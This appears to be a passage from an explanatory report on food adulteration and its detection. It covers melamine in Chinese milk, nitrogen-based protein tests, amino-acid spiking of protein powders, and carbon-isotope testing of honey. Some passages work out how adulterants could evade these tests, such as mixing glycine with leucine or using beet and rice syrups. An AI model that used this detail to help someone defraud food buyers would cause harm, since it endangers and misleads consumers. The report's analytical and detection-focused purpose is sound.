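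The nitrogen test was also hard to replace. Markus Lipp, director of food standards at USP, an American organisation that sets standards for medicines and food ingredients, said in AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront* that all regulations on protein in trade refer to specific methods, generally Kjeldahl. Changing them would require many parties to cooperate. Lipp knew the process from the inside, so his account is good evidence about the official standards, but it does not explain why a dairy could not keep the nitrogen test and also check some of its milk for melamine.

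IRGC blames divided responsibility, quoting a 2009 paper on the crisis which argues that China had too many departments in charge of food safety. On 24 July 2008, for example, a urologist at a children's hospital told the quality regulator about kidney stones in babies who drank Sanlu formula and asked it to pass his observations to epidemiologists. The regulator told him to ask the health department. Leading dairies were also exempt from government inspection until the authorities withdrew the exemption on 18 September. This evidence concerns supervision of the dairies and the response to sick children, and there is less on whether anybody had the job of working out how to beat the protein test. A USP panel was still drawing up a list of potential protein adulterants after the melamine cases, which may suggest that nobody did.

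Competition for milk has better support. IRGC says that demand had grown so fast that suppliers could barely keep up, which fits Gale and Hu's account of rivalry among buyers. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported that rivals paid more than Sanlu for milk, and that Sanlu's inspections had become lax by 2005. A dairy that turned away a suspicious tanker could expect the dealer to sell the milk to a competitor, which pushes the expected penalty s in the first section's model close to zero.

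Scarcity also explains why the cheating continued for almost eighteen months after American laboratories had identified melamine. By then dairies could have known what to look for, but if they had found it, they would have had to reject milk they badly needed. The evidence for this is still circumstantial, and a comparison between dairies that were short of milk and those that had plenty would be stronger.

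Many people in the trade also thought melamine was safe. IRGC says they had little reason to think otherwise unless they knew of a 1983 American study that found bladder stones in rats at high doses. This belief probably made it easier for dealers to use the powder, but it doesn't excuse a dairy that paid for milk and received a watered-down product.

### The prosecutions

In the pet food case, a US federal grand jury indicted two Chinese nationals and their businesses in 2008, along with the importer ChemNutra and its two top executives, over an alleged scheme to import products contaminated with melamine (FeedNavigator, *Thai authorities find melamine in imported feed*, 2016).

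Li Changjiang, the head of China's national quality regulator, resigned under pressure on 22 September 2008 after an official inquiry blamed him for negligent supervision. Shijiazhuang's mayor had already left office. The authorities also acted against some of the people who had raised the alarm. On 2 January 2009, police detained five parents of sick children after a group of families held a news conference.

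The main sentences came on 22 January. Tian Wenhua, who had run Sanlu, received life in prison and a fine of 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million). The court fined Sanlu itself 50 million yuan, although the company was already bankrupt. Zhang Yujun, the powder maker, and Geng Jinping, the milk dealer, received death sentences, and China executed both men on 24 November 2009.

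## What changed in protein testing after 2008, and what took melamine's place?

Buyers who know about melamine can either add a separate melamine test to the nitrogen test or replace the nitrogen test with one that measures something only protein has. Regulators and food companies mostly added the melamine test. It detects melamine very well, but the nitrogen test still counts urea, free amino acids and other cheap nitrogen compounds as protein.

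### Testing for melamine

By September 2009 the FDA had published six methods for detecting melamine, according to AOCS. Several use mass spectrometry, which identifies compounds by the masses of their charged molecules and fragments. Researchers in Zurich developed a version that takes 30 seconds per sample and detects a few nanograms of melamine per gram of milk. A kit from the University of Minnesota uses an enzyme that releases ammonia from melamine and a reagent that turns the ammonia blue.

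Methods this sensitive also find melamine in unadulterated food. Traces come from packaging, pesticides and fertilisers, usually at less than 1 milligram per kilogram. Gossner and colleagues point out that under a "zero tolerance" rule, the real limit depends on how sensitive the laboratory's method is. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, therefore set numerical limits. WHO's *International experts limit melamine levels in food* (2010) gives them as 1 milligram per kilogram for powdered infant formula and 2.5 for other food and animal feed. Two years later, the commission added a limit of 0.15 for liquid infant milk, according to UN News' *UN food standards body sets new regulations to help improve consumer health* (2012). Powder at the 1 milligram limit has roughly this concentration once mixed with water.

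A seller who stays within these limits gains almost nothing, because melamine at 2.5 milligrams per kilogram raises a protein reading by only about 0.001 percentage points. Raising it by 0.1 percentage points would take about 235 milligrams per kilogram, or 94 times the limit.

But a melamine test is targeted, meaning it looks only for an adulterant already known. *Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein*, an article by Jeffrey Moore, Markus Lipp and James Griffiths of USP for the Institute of Food Technologists, stresses this weakness. By late 2007 the trade knew about melamine in wheat gluten but did not conclude that other protein-rich ingredients were just as vulnerable.

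Companies may also stop testing for an adulterant when the results keep coming back clean. It makes sense to spend the money on a more likely one, but the first can then return. The article's example is urea, which a German paper had reported in animal feed by 1959. Concern about urea in wheat later faded, perhaps because monitoring worked, and in 1988 urea turned up in wheat again. The example would be more convincing with figures for how much wheat laboratories were still testing by then.

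### Measuring protein itself

Moore, Lipp and Griffiths prefer measuring an ingredient's purity to testing for substances that should not be in it. A purity test might miss a small dose of adulterant, because detecting 900 milligrams per kilogram would require a laboratory to distinguish 99.91 per cent purity from 100 per cent. They argue that cheats usually need to add much more than that, and that halving the cost of wheat gluten would take 10 per cent melamine.

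Their answer fits gluten better than milk, where 1.1 grams of melamine per kilogram was enough to hide 20 per cent added water in the earlier example. A protein measurement could still catch that milk, because the laboratory would need to detect the missing 4.7 grams of protein, 16 per cent of the required minimum, rather than the gram of melamine.

Moore and colleagues reviewed the possible methods in a 2010 paper. They found several promising but thought all of them needed more evaluation before routine use.

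One approach separates the protein before measuring nitrogen. The analyst adds trichloroacetic acid to milk until the acid makes up about 12 per cent of the mixture, as described in a standard sold by DIN Media (2016). The protein clumps together and she filters it out, while melamine, urea and free amino acids stay in the liquid. She then either measures the nitrogen in the solid or subtracts the nitrogen in the liquid from the total. For the watered milk in the example, the ordinary test gives 2.95 per cent protein and this one gives about 2.48. A cheaper protein that clumps in acid, such as soy, would still pass. The test would also undercount the protein in some unadulterated products, because manufacturers sometimes break protein into short pieces to make it easier to digest, and the shortest pieces stay in the liquid.

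In amino acid analysis, the laboratory heats the sample in strong acid until the protein splits into its amino acids, then separates them, measures each one and adds them up. Melamine and urea aren't amino acids, so they don't add to the total. Free amino acids do add to it, unless the laboratory measures them separately before splitting the protein. The method is also slow.

In dye binding, the analyst adds a coloured dye that attaches to protein and settles out with it, so a paler liquid means more protein. The dye attaches to only three amino acids (arginine, histidine and lysine), according to American Laboratory's *Protein Testing Enters the 21st Century*, an article promoting a dye-binding analyser. Proteins contain different amounts of those three, so each food needs its own calibration. A seller could also profit by substituting a cheaper protein that binds more dye.

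Infrared instruments are the fastest option. Chemical bonds absorb infrared light at characteristic wavelengths, and a computer can use the absorption pattern to estimate a sample's composition or run a fingerprint test. Dairies already use these instruments widely, alongside checks of freezing point and fat composition, according to Prepared Foods' *PROTEIN-BASED Food Ingredients*. Researchers have since tried them on sports powders, and *Detecting Low Concentrations of Nitrogen-Based Adulterants in Whey Protein Powder* examined whether a handheld scanner could work through a plastic bag. But a small dose of adulterant may change the pattern less than ordinary differences in breed, region or processing do.

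The table shows how five additions to milk or milk powder would affect the results of the chemical tests. "Counted" means the test includes the substance in its protein result.

| Addition | Total nitrogen | Melamine test | Acid precipitation | Total amino acids | Dye binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine | Counted | Detected | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Urea | Counted | Missed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
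| Glycine, a free amino acid | Counted | Missed | Excluded | Counted | Excluded |
| Hydrolysed leather protein | Counted | Missed | Partly counted | Counted | Partly counted |
| Soy protein | Counted | Missed | Counted | Counted | Counted |

In June 2009, USP brought together people from government, industry and universities to discuss these methods. They agreed that the trade would need two tests, a general one (Kjeldahl or Dumas) and a specific one (amino acid analysis). Together, these tests would have detected melamine and urea.

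### Total nitrogen in 2026

The official methods still rely mainly on nitrogen. China, which had the strongest reason to change, issued a new protein standard in March 2025 that took effect that September. *GB 5009.5-2025* (2025), from the National Health Commission, gives laboratories three methods: Kjeldahl, a version of Kjeldahl that measures the ammonia by colour, and combustion. All three would count melamine as protein. The standard also suggests calibrating the combustion instrument with pure urea, which contains no protein but is a reasonable way to check an instrument that measures nitrogen.

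The international standard for crude protein in milk also covers infant formula and whey powder. According to IDF's *Milk and milk products* (2014), its results will be inaccurate if the product contains nitrogen from anything other than milk. A companion standard covers true protein, using the acid method, and ISO's *Milk and milk products* (2016) lists it as confirmed in 2021 and still current. But it applies only to liquid milk, while the highest melamine levels in 2008 were in powders.

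American rules let a company calculate the protein on its label as 6.25 times the nitrogen. According to Meyer's *FDA Boosts Protein Preemption Defense*, FDA guidance also accepts a figure based on amino acids, but a company can use whichever method suits it. In 2014 the American Herbal Products Association, a trade body, asked the FDA to drop the nitrogen method and exclude free amino acids from the protein declared on labels. The rule was still in place in 2023, when a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a complaint against Kellogg (Daily Intake, *9th circuit affirms that challenges to allegedly misleading protein claims preempted*, 2023).

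A few parts of the trade are moving towards measuring true protein. A 2026 draft from CFNA, a Chinese chamber of commerce for food importers and exporters, sets out how to produce dried black soldier fly larvae for animal feed and includes an annex on measuring true protein. Insect shells contain nitrogen that isn't in protein, so the ordinary test overstates the protein even when nobody cheats. But the annex is only informative, so producers don't have to use it.

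Nitrogen tests still have the advantage of low cost and work on many foods, which matters when the world produces more than 400 million tonnes of food protein a year. The need to test many foods doesn't explain their use on liquid milk. The IFT article cites a 2006 paper for the acid method, so dairies could have measured true protein two years before the scandal. Cost, habit and the regulations that name Kjeldahl more likely explain why dairies kept using nitrogen tests.

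### What came after melamine

Melamine itself came back first. On 31 December 2009, five weeks after the executions of Zhang Yujun and Geng Jinping, the state news agency Xinhua reported it in products from the Shanghai Panda Dairy Company. *Melamine in Chinese Powdered Milk…Again* (Ferguson, 2010) reports that the authorities closed the plant, arrested three executives and recalled its milk from seven provinces. *Melamine in Chinese milk* (Nestle, 2010) notes that the company had also been implicated in 2008. The contamination is well documented, but the claim that people in the industry had known about it since April 2009 is weaker, because it comes from a Chinese newspaper that did not identify its sources.

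More tainted powder appeared in China in 2010, and officials attributed much of it to stock from 2008 that should have been destroyed. Gossner and colleagues describe South African milk powder that contained melamine because dairy cattle had eaten feed left over from the 2007 scandal. Melamine in a later product therefore doesn't prove that someone added it recently. Thai authorities were still finding melamine in imported feed in 2016, according to FeedNavigator.

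Melamine's chemical relatives look like poor replacements for it. Cyanuric acid is about a third nitrogen, so it raises a protein reading only half as much as melamine does. Of 40 Sanlu powders collected from children's homes, 73 per cent contained cyanuric acid, but at a median of 1.2 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 1,900 for melamine. At that level it was probably an impurity in the melamine.

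Urea has a longer record as an adulterant. It appeared in the wheat case of 1988, and Li Jie described farmers adding it to milk before they had melamine. Urea is harder to police than melamine because milk naturally contains some, so a laboratory has to decide how much is too much.

The evidence for hydrolysed leather protein is weaker. Its makers break down hide scraps into short chains of amino acids, which dissolve in milk and register as protein in a nitrogen test. Laboratories can detect it by testing for hydroxyproline, an amino acid abundant in leather but almost absent from milk protein. In December 2008, China's health ministry listed hydrolysed leather protein among substances that sellers might be adding to food illegally, which shows that officials considered the fraud plausible. Barbara Demick's report that dealers preferred melamine to hydrolysed animal protein suggests that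 some had tried something similar. Neither the listing nor the report establishes that leather protein replaced melamine after 2008.

### Amino acids in protein powder

The best-documented replacements for melamine are cheap free amino acids and creatine, a nitrogen-rich supplement that athletes take for strength. Makers of sports powders can add either one to raise the nitrogen reading, a practice critics call protein spiking or nitrogen spiking. These additives are mostly harmless and often appear on the label. Free amino acids are the building blocks of protein, but they do not act like protein in the body, according to Natural Products Insider, so a customer who pays for whey protein gets less than she expects.

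Take a 30-gram scoop of whey concentrate that is 80 per cent protein, which gives 24 grams of protein. A manufacturer replaces 5 grams of the concentrate with glycine, one of the simplest amino acids. The scoop now has 20 grams of real protein. Glycine is 18.7 per cent nitrogen, so at the American factor of 6.25 each gram counts as 1.17 grams of protein, and the nitrogen test gives

20 + 5 × 1.17 = 25.8 grams

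The powder has lost a sixth of its protein and its reading has gone up.

Amino acid analysis does better, but not by much. Splitting a protein adds water to each amino acid, and the laboratory subtracts that water when it adds them up. After the subtraction, a gram of glycine counts as 0.76 grams of protein:

20 + 5 × 0.76 = 23.8 grams

This is almost exactly what the unadulterated scoop contains. A laboratory running both tests, as the 2009 workshop recommended, might notice that they disagree by 2 grams. A careful cheat can remove that clue too by mixing glycine with leucine, another amino acid. Each gram of leucine counts as 0.67 grams in the nitrogen test and 0.86 in the amino acid total. If the 5 grams are one third glycine and two thirds leucine, the nitrogen test gives 24.2 grams and the amino acid total gives 24.1.

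The laboratory can still detect the added glycine if it measures the individual amino acids as well as their total. A scoop of real whey contains about half a gram of glycine, while the scoop with 5 grams added contains roughly ten times as much. Measuring the free amino acids before breaking down the protein would reveal either mixture.

The court cases involve doses of this size and larger. In *Gubala v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc.* (2016), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a customer alleged that a powder labelled with 26 grams of protein had only 21.8 grams of whey protein, and he attached a laboratory report. The judge allowed the case to continue and listed eight similar suits. The plaintiff in *Durnford v. MusclePharm Corp.* (2018) alleged a much bigger gap, between 40 grams on the label and 19.4 in the product. Making up that difference would take almost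 18 grams of glycine per serving, or about 12 grams of creatine. MusclePharm denied spiking its products.

MusclePharm's label listed the amino acids and creatine as ingredients, so they were not undeclared adulterants. The customer objected to the company counting them towards the 40 grams of protein. The appeals court held that federal law barred a challenge to the figure itself, because FDA rules allow companies to calculate it from nitrogen. But he could pursue his claim that the label misled him about where the protein came from, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Durnford v. MusclePharm Corp* (2018). The label had attributed all 40 grams to beef protein and lactoferrin, a milk protein. A company that made no such claim about its sources would have been safer from this kind of lawsuit.

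These numbers are allegations, and at least two of the suits involving MusclePharm ended in settlements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Dietary Supplements*. The numbers also don't measure how common spiking is, since lawyers have little reason to sue over a powder that matches its label. The practice is better established than any single case. The Illinois court accepted that the nitrogen method lets a manufacturer raise its declared protein this way, and the industry had discussed it openly.

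Spiking is much more profitable now than when most of these suits began. Whey concentrate cost $32,000 a tonne in June 2026, up from $5,500 three years earlier (Nicolle, 2026, *Protein brands grapple with soaring whey costs amid heightened demand*). If glycine costs $3,000 a tonne (an assumed price), replacing 5 grams of whey with glycine in each scoop saves 14.5 cents a scoop, or $145,000 per million scoops. At the 2023 whey price, it would save 1.25 cents a scoop.

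Higher prices also reward a company that simply puts in less protein. Stern (2026) reports in *Ryse sued over alleged protein shortfalls in Clear Protein Drinks* that a Californian customer sued Ryse Up Sports Nutrition in August 2026, alleging that its clear protein drinks contained 6 to 11 per cent less protein than the 22 grams declared. That would leave 19.6 to 20.7 grams. An ordinary nitrogen test can reveal a shortfall like this unless someone has filled the gap with amino acids.

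## How does the carbon isotope test for honey work, and which syrups does it miss?

Unlike milk dealers, sellers who dilute honey with syrup don't need a second substance to hide the dilution. Syrup can consist mostly of the same two sugars as honey, fructose and glucose, so measuring those sugars reveals little. Judprasong, Sinpoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Synergistic Approach Combining Stable Carbon Isotope Ratio Analysis and Melissopalynology*, mixed several syrups into genuine longan honey from Thailand. Mixtures that were half high-fructose syrup, or half invert sugar (table sugar split into fructose and glucose), still had less than 5 per cent sucrose and more than 60 per cent fructose and glucose, as food standards require for honey.

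The carbon isotope test distinguishes sugars by the type of plant that made them. Sucrose from sugar beet and sugar cane is chemically identical but differs in its carbon isotopes, according to *CCQM K140*, a report from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The test detects syrup from maize or cane, but it misses syrup from beet, rice, wheat or cassava because those plants take up carbon in the same way as most of the flowers bees visit.

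### Light and heavy carbon

About 1.1 per cent of carbon atoms are carbon-13, and nearly all the rest are carbon-12. The proportion varies so little that chemists report it as a difference from a reference material, in parts per thousand:

δ13C = (R of the sample ÷ R of the reference − 1) × 1,000

R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. Honey at −25‰ has a ratio 2.5 per cent lower than the reference. About 1,078 of every 100,000 carbon atoms in that honey are carbon-13, compared with about 1,095 in corn syrup at −10‰, and the test depends on detecting this difference of about 17 atoms.

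To measure the carbon isotopes, a laboratory burns a tiny amount of honey and feeds the carbon dioxide into a mass spectrometer (Kerkvliet and Meijer, 2000). The instrument separates the heavier molecules from the lighter ones and compares how many there are of each. Repeat measurements usually agree to within about 0.2‰.

Plants differ in δ13C because they capture carbon dioxide in different ways. The air has a δ13C of around −8‰. In C3 plants, about 90 per cent of plants, an enzyme called rubisco captures carbon dioxide directly, and the first product has three carbon atoms. Rubisco reacts a little faster with the lighter gas, and much of the heavier gas drifts back out of the leaf. C4 plants first bind the carbon dioxide into a compound with four carbon atoms, then move it to cells deeper in the leaf, where they release the gas for rubisco to capture. Little of the gas escapes from those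 cells, so rubisco uses most of both the lighter and the heavier gas.

As a result, C3 plants have δ13C values of about −32 to −22‰ and C4 plants about −16 to −8‰. The two ranges don't overlap, so even a modest amount of C4 sugar can noticeably change a honey's reading. The values below come from *Improved detection of honey adulteration by measuring differences between 13C/12C stable carbon* (Elflein and Raezke, 2008), except those for cassava, which come from Judprasong and colleagues.

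| Product | Plant group | δ13C (‰) | Does the standard isotope test detect it in honey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine honey, 451 samples | Mostly C3 | −27.3 to −23.0 | – |
| High-fructose corn syrup | C4 | −9.8 to −9.5 | Yes |
| Cane sugar | C4 | −12.2 to −10.3 | Yes, but the amount is approximate |
| Beet sugar | C3 | −26.4 to −24.3 | No |
| Rice syrup | C3 | −27.4 to −26.1 | No |
| Cassava syrups | C3 | −27.2 to −26.9 | No |

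One syrup that Judprasong and colleagues bought was labelled as containing rice and barley, both C3 plants, but its carbon isotope value was −18.8‰. They concluded that it contained undeclared C4 sugar.

### From a fixed range to an internal standard

Makers of high-fructose corn syrup convert part of the glucose from maize starch into fructose, which makes the syrup's sugars similar to honey's. In 1977, a German group and an American group that included the honey chemist Jonathan White independently showed that carbon isotopes could reveal maize and cane sugars in honey. Elflein and Raezke call the method a milestone because it could detect syrups that imitated honey's sugars.

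The early test compared each honey with a fixed range. By the late 1980s, chemists generally accepted −27.5 to −23.5‰ as the range for pure honey. They treated readings between −23.5 and −21.5‰ as questionable and ran a second, chemical test on those samples. With a fixed range, a seller whose honey naturally reads −27‰ can replace a fifth of it with corn syrup and still get a reading of about −23.5‰. The range also casts suspicion on genuine honey with an unusually high reading.

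White improved the test by using each honey's own protein as the reference. Honey contains roughly 0.2 to 0.6 per cent protein, which normally has about the same δ13C as the sugars. Syrup contains almost no protein, so adding corn syrup raises the δ13C of the whole honey but not that of its protein. The protein therefore indicates what the honey's δ13C was before the syrup was added.

White and Winters (1989), in *Honey protein as internal standard for stable carbon isotope ratio detection*, used 50 certified samples of pure honey to set a limit. They proposed that honey is adulterated if its carbon isotope ratio differs from that of its protein by 1‰ or more. They also tried the method on 38 honeys that the older test had classed as questionable or adulterated. The new method lowered the smallest detectable addition of C4 sugar from about 20 per cent to 7 per cent. AOAC International, an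 association that publishes official laboratory methods, adopted it as method 998.12. The association's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) dates the first version to 1998 and a revision to 2013.

Most of the work is in extracting the protein. *Authentication of Indian Honey Based on Carbon Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis* (Dua, Bahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The analyst dissolves about 10 grams of honey in water, adds sodium tungstate and sulfuric acid, and warms the mixture to 80 °C until the protein forms visible clumps. She separates the clumps in a centrifuge, rinses them repeatedly to remove the sugar, and dries them. Then she burns a fraction of a milligram of the protein and, in a separate run, the same of the honey.

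Mistakes in extracting the protein can make a genuine honey fail. Rogers (2013) traced false positives in New Zealand's manuka honey to pollen that came out with the protein, and tested extra filtering and centrifuging to remove it. Acacia and lavender honeys contain so little protein that the measurement is less certain. Some honeys yield no protein at all, so the laboratory has no reference to compare them with. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Authenticity determination of honeys with non-extractable proteins by means of elemental analyzer*, used 53 pure honeys to set limits for these cases based only on measurements of the honey and its main sugars.

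### The formula and two jars of honey

Method 998.12 converts the two readings into an estimated percentage of C4 sugar:

% C4 sugar = (δprotein − δhoney) ÷ (δprotein + 9.7) × 100

The 9.7 comes from the average δ13C of corn syrup, −9.7‰. The numerator is the difference in δ13C between the honey and its protein, and the denominator is what that difference would be if the honey were all corn syrup. A honey fails if the result is above 7 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 1‰.

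Take a honey that reads −25‰, with protein also at −25‰. A seller replaces 20 per cent of it with corn syrup at −10‰. The mixture reads

0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−10) = −22‰

and the formula gives

(−25 + 22) ÷ (−25 + 9.7) × 100 = 19.6 per cent

The test rejects this honey and estimates the amount of syrup almost exactly. Now suppose the seller uses beet or rice syrup at −26‰ instead:

0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−26) = −25.2‰

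(−25 + 25.2) ÷ (−25 + 9.7) × 100 = −1.3 per cent

The method counts a negative result as zero, so this honey passes as containing no C4 sugar. That result is correct, since neither beet nor rice is a C4 plant, but a fifth of the jar is still syrup. A jar that was half beet syrup would measure −25.5‰ and also pass.

In the first section's model, beet syrup has a k of 1, while corn syrup has a k close to 0 because the test subtracts nearly all of it.

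The test underestimates cane syrup, which at −12‰ changes the honey's isotope value less than corn syrup does. A 20 per cent addition registers as 17 per cent, and a seller could add about 8 per cent before exceeding the limit. The natural difference between a honey and its protein matters more. Elflein and Raezke tested a genuine Latin American honey that read 1.1‰ lower than its protein. A seller could replace about 13 per cent of that honey with corn syrup before it failed, according to the formula.

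A stricter limit would leave less room for added syrup but would reject some genuine honeys. The largest apparent C4 content among the 451 genuine samples was 5.7 per cent, so a limit of 5 per cent would have rejected at least one of them.

The test could also be changed to reject honeys that read much lower than their protein, instead of counting them as zero, because some C3 syrups read lower than most honey. Dua and colleagues tried this on 98 Indian honeys they collected as authentic, treating anything beyond 7 per cent in either direction as adulterated. The share that passed fell from 94 to 82 per cent. The rule would also catch little beet or rice syrup. Even the rice syrup in the Thai experiment, at −28.3‰, would have to make up about 30 per cent of the honey in the example to lower its reading by 1‰.

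The standard test is still useful for detecting maize and cane syrups. *Determining the Authenticity of Ghanaian Honeys Using Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis (SIRA)* (Kpattah, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found two honeys in Ghana with an estimated C4 sugar content of 78 to 79 per cent. But in the European Union, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a version of the isotope test ineffective on suspicious imports and concluded that sellers had switched from maize and cane syrups to rice, wheat and beet syrups.

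### Measuring each sugar separately

A reading for whole honey is an average, so it can hide differences between the sugars. Liquid chromatography–isotope ratio mass spectrometry, or LC-IRMS, measures the sugars separately. The analyst dissolves a little honey in water and pumps it through a column that slows some sugars more than others, so fructose, glucose, disaccharides (two sugar units) and trisaccharides (three) come out at different times. A chemical reaction turns each into carbon dioxide, and the mass spectrometer measures the δ13C of that gas.

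The column has to run on pure water because acetonitrile, which laboratories often use to separate sugars, contains carbon that would swamp the signal. A run takes about 45 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for burning a sample of whole honey.

Elflein and Raezke, who worked at a commercial testing laboratory in Bremen, combined these readings with those for the honey and its protein. They proposed two new limits:

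- The δ13C of fructose and glucose may differ by no more than 1‰.
- No two of the readings for protein, fructose, glucose, disaccharides and trisaccharides may differ by more than 2.1‰.

They kept the old limit on the carbon isotope difference between honey and its protein. They also added a check for oligosaccharides, longer chains of sugar units that they did not detect in genuine honey.

One of their examples shows that a honey's average δ13C can hide differences between its sugars. An acacia honey measured −24.6‰ and its protein −25.2‰, which gives 3.9 per cent C4 sugar, so the honey passes. But its fructose measured −23.8‰ and its glucose −26.0‰. In genuine honey the two sugars have nearly the same δ13C, so a difference of 2.2‰ suggests that some of the sugar came from elsewhere.

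The method can also detect some C3 syrup. Another honey passed the standard test with an estimated C4 content of zero, but the carbon isotope values of its fructose and trisaccharides differed by 3.1‰, and it contained oligosaccharides. Elflein and Raezke suspected rice syrup. They added about 11 per cent rice syrup to a genuine honey and got the same pattern. This match is stronger evidence than a reading outside a limit.

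They ran a more systematic trial, adding a commercial syrup to genuine acacia honey. The syrup contained both C3 and C4 sugars and had a carbon isotope value of −19.8‰. The table shows the results.

| Syrup added | C4 sugar by formula | Standard test | Test with separated sugars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| 10% | 1.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 20% | 5.5% | Pass | Fail |
| 50% | 13.7% | Fail | Fail |

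The standard test could not detect this syrup below about 27 per cent, and it badly underestimated the amount. Testing the sugars separately lowered the detection limit to about 8 per cent, because the carbon isotope values of the syrup's glucose (−10.9‰) and fructose (−22.8‰) don't occur together in honey.

Beet syrup is harder to detect this way. If the syrup in the earlier example had both fructose and glucose at −26‰, a 20 per cent addition would move each from −25 to −25.2‰, and the difference between them would stay at zero. The test would then depend on the disaccharides, trisaccharides and oligosaccharides. These make up a small part of honey, but in an adulterated jar they may come largely from the syrup. A syrup that contains few of them would be hard to detect.

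Elflein and Raezke also tested 684 honeys that were already suspect on other evidence. The standard test flagged about 20 of them (3 per cent) and the new test about 230 (34 per cent). Most of the 230 were not independently confirmed as adulterated, so the result doesn't establish how many the new test flagged correctly. That depends on how rarely genuine honey exceeds the test's limits.

### Genuine honeys outside the limits

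The limits came from the 451 genuine honeys, which represented 25 countries. None had a difference of more than 2.1‰. Elflein and Raezke multiplied the largest standard deviation for any pair of readings, 0.7‰, by three, which they said gave 99.7 per cent confidence.

That calculation works only if the average difference is zero, and for some pairs it wasn't. Disaccharides read 0.9‰ lower than trisaccharides on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6‰, so the limit of 2.1‰ is only two standard deviations from the average. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 2 per cent of genuine honeys would fail on this pair alone, or around 10 of the 451. None did, possibly because the many other authenticity checks on the reference honeys, including the older isotope test, had excluded genuine but unusual honeys.

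Later studies found far more failures. In a Chinese study published in 2020, researchers tested unadulterated honeys of different kinds from various parts of the country with both methods and compared results between laboratories. All the honeys passed the standard test for C4 sugar and met the 1‰ limit for fructose and glucose, but about 70 per cent fell outside the 2.1‰ limit. The researchers concluded that the method could not reliably detect C3 syrup in Chinese honey.

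India had written the same limits into its food rules in 2018. Dua and colleagues applied them to their 98 honeys, from 19 botanical sources, and 46 failed the 2.1‰ limit. As in China, the main cause was a large difference in isotope readings between the disaccharides and the protein. The disaccharides tended to have lower readings than the other sugars, probably because the reactions that form them favour lighter carbon.

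Some of these honeys may not have been pure. Beekeepers feed sugar to colonies when flowers are scarce, and some of it can end up in the honey even if no one adds syrup to the jar. The Indian honeys that failed the C4 test came from colonies fed with sugar, and one had an apparent C4 content of almost 29 per cent. Although these samples counted as authentic, the results look more like correct detections than false positives.

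Feeding is a less convincing explanation for the many more samples that failed only the 2.1‰ limit. Cane sugar would raise the reading for disaccharides, but the disaccharides in the Indian samples had unusually low readings. Feeding with C3 sugar could still have played a part, and Dua and colleagues call for more research on feeding practices. A useful experiment would compare honey from hives that received no sugar with honey from neighbouring hives that did, with the same flowers available to both and the same laboratory testing all the samples.

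Measurement error may add to the problem. *Results of an Interlaboratory Comparison of a Liquid Chromatography–Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Aries, De Rudder and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 14 laboratories and six honeys. Repeat readings within a laboratory had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for fructose and glucose, but up to 2.8 per cent for trisaccharides. At −25‰, 2.8 per cent is 0.7‰, a third of the permitted difference of 2.1‰. That limit applies to the largest gap among several readings, so one poor measurement can make a honey fail.

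Whatever the cause, a limit that rejects 70 per cent of a country's genuine honey can't show that a particular jar from that country is adulterated. But a looser limit would miss more adulterated honey. With a limit of 3.5‰, the honey with 11 per cent rice syrup would have passed this part of the test, and only its oligosaccharides would have revealed the syrup. Limits based on local honey might reduce false positives while missing less adulterated honey than a looser general limit would, but only if laboratories can obtain local samples that are reliably pure.

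So far, the European standard for LC-IRMS in honey, *Food authenticity* (2024), covers only how to measure the sugars. Laboratories compare their results with guidance values that experts have agreed, which makes it easier to revise a bad limit without changing the laboratory method.

### Syrups with the same isotopes as honey

The other weakness is harder to fix. The European Commission says that some syrups on the market match honey's isotopic composition, and that isotope ratio mass spectrometry cannot detect honey adulterated with them. It says this after describing LC-IRMS, the refinement that separates the sugars, so the warning appears to cover that method as well as the standard test.

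Laboratories can already distinguish corn syrup from honey easily, and a more precise instrument might reveal smaller doses of a syrup whose δ13C differs from honey's by 1 or 2‰. Extra precision doesn't help when the difference is smaller than the natural variation between genuine honeys, because the reading is still consistent with pure honey. A stricter limit would then reject more genuine honey without singling out the adulterated jars. To find such a syrup, a laboratory has to measure something other than carbon isotopes, such as traces left by the syrup's manufacture or DNA from its source plant.

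Syrup has many legitimate uses, so the existence of these syrups does not show how much of them goes into honey. A honey that passes method 998.12 probably contains little maize or cane sugar, and one that also passes LC-IRMS probably contains little of the cruder C3 syrups. But even a honey that passes both tests could contain a large share of well-matched syrup.

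## How have syrup makers and laboratories responded to each other?

Chemists knew about the gap in the isotope test from the start. In 1998, the year the first version of method 998.12 appeared, the chemist Anklam noted in a review that laboratories could not prove that C3 sugars such as beet sugar had been added to honey. Walker, Cowen and colleagues (2022) cite that review in *Honey authenticity*, a paper from the UK's Government Chemist, which settles disputes over food analysis. Laboratories have since looked for traces that manufacturing leaves in syrup, and then for differences in the composition of the honey as a whole.

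### Sugar ratios and a change of plant

A simple check is the ratio of fructose to glucose, which should be between 1 and 1.2 in pure honey, according to the European Commission (2025). Adding plain glucose syrup would lower the ratio. High-fructose corn syrup passed this check, but laboratories then detected corn syrup with the isotope test.

Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023), in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, report the Joint Research Centre's tests of 320 imported consignments. The Centre concluded that sellers had switched to syrup made from other plants, and the report calls the isotope results "a clear indication" that they no longer used maize or cane syrup. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) says only that the same result "may indicate" a total or partial replacement.

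A seller who doesn't expect an isotope test has no reason to give up cane sugar. Investigators in India found 20 and 27 per cent C4 sugar in two retail honeys in 2020, and the two Ghanaian honeys mentioned earlier contained almost 80 per cent.

### Traces of the factory

Rice, wheat and maize syrups are made from starch, which consists of long chains of glucose. Manufacturers use enzymes to cut the chains into single sugars and to turn some of the glucose into fructose. Small amounts of the enzymes and some partly cut chains can remain in the syrup.

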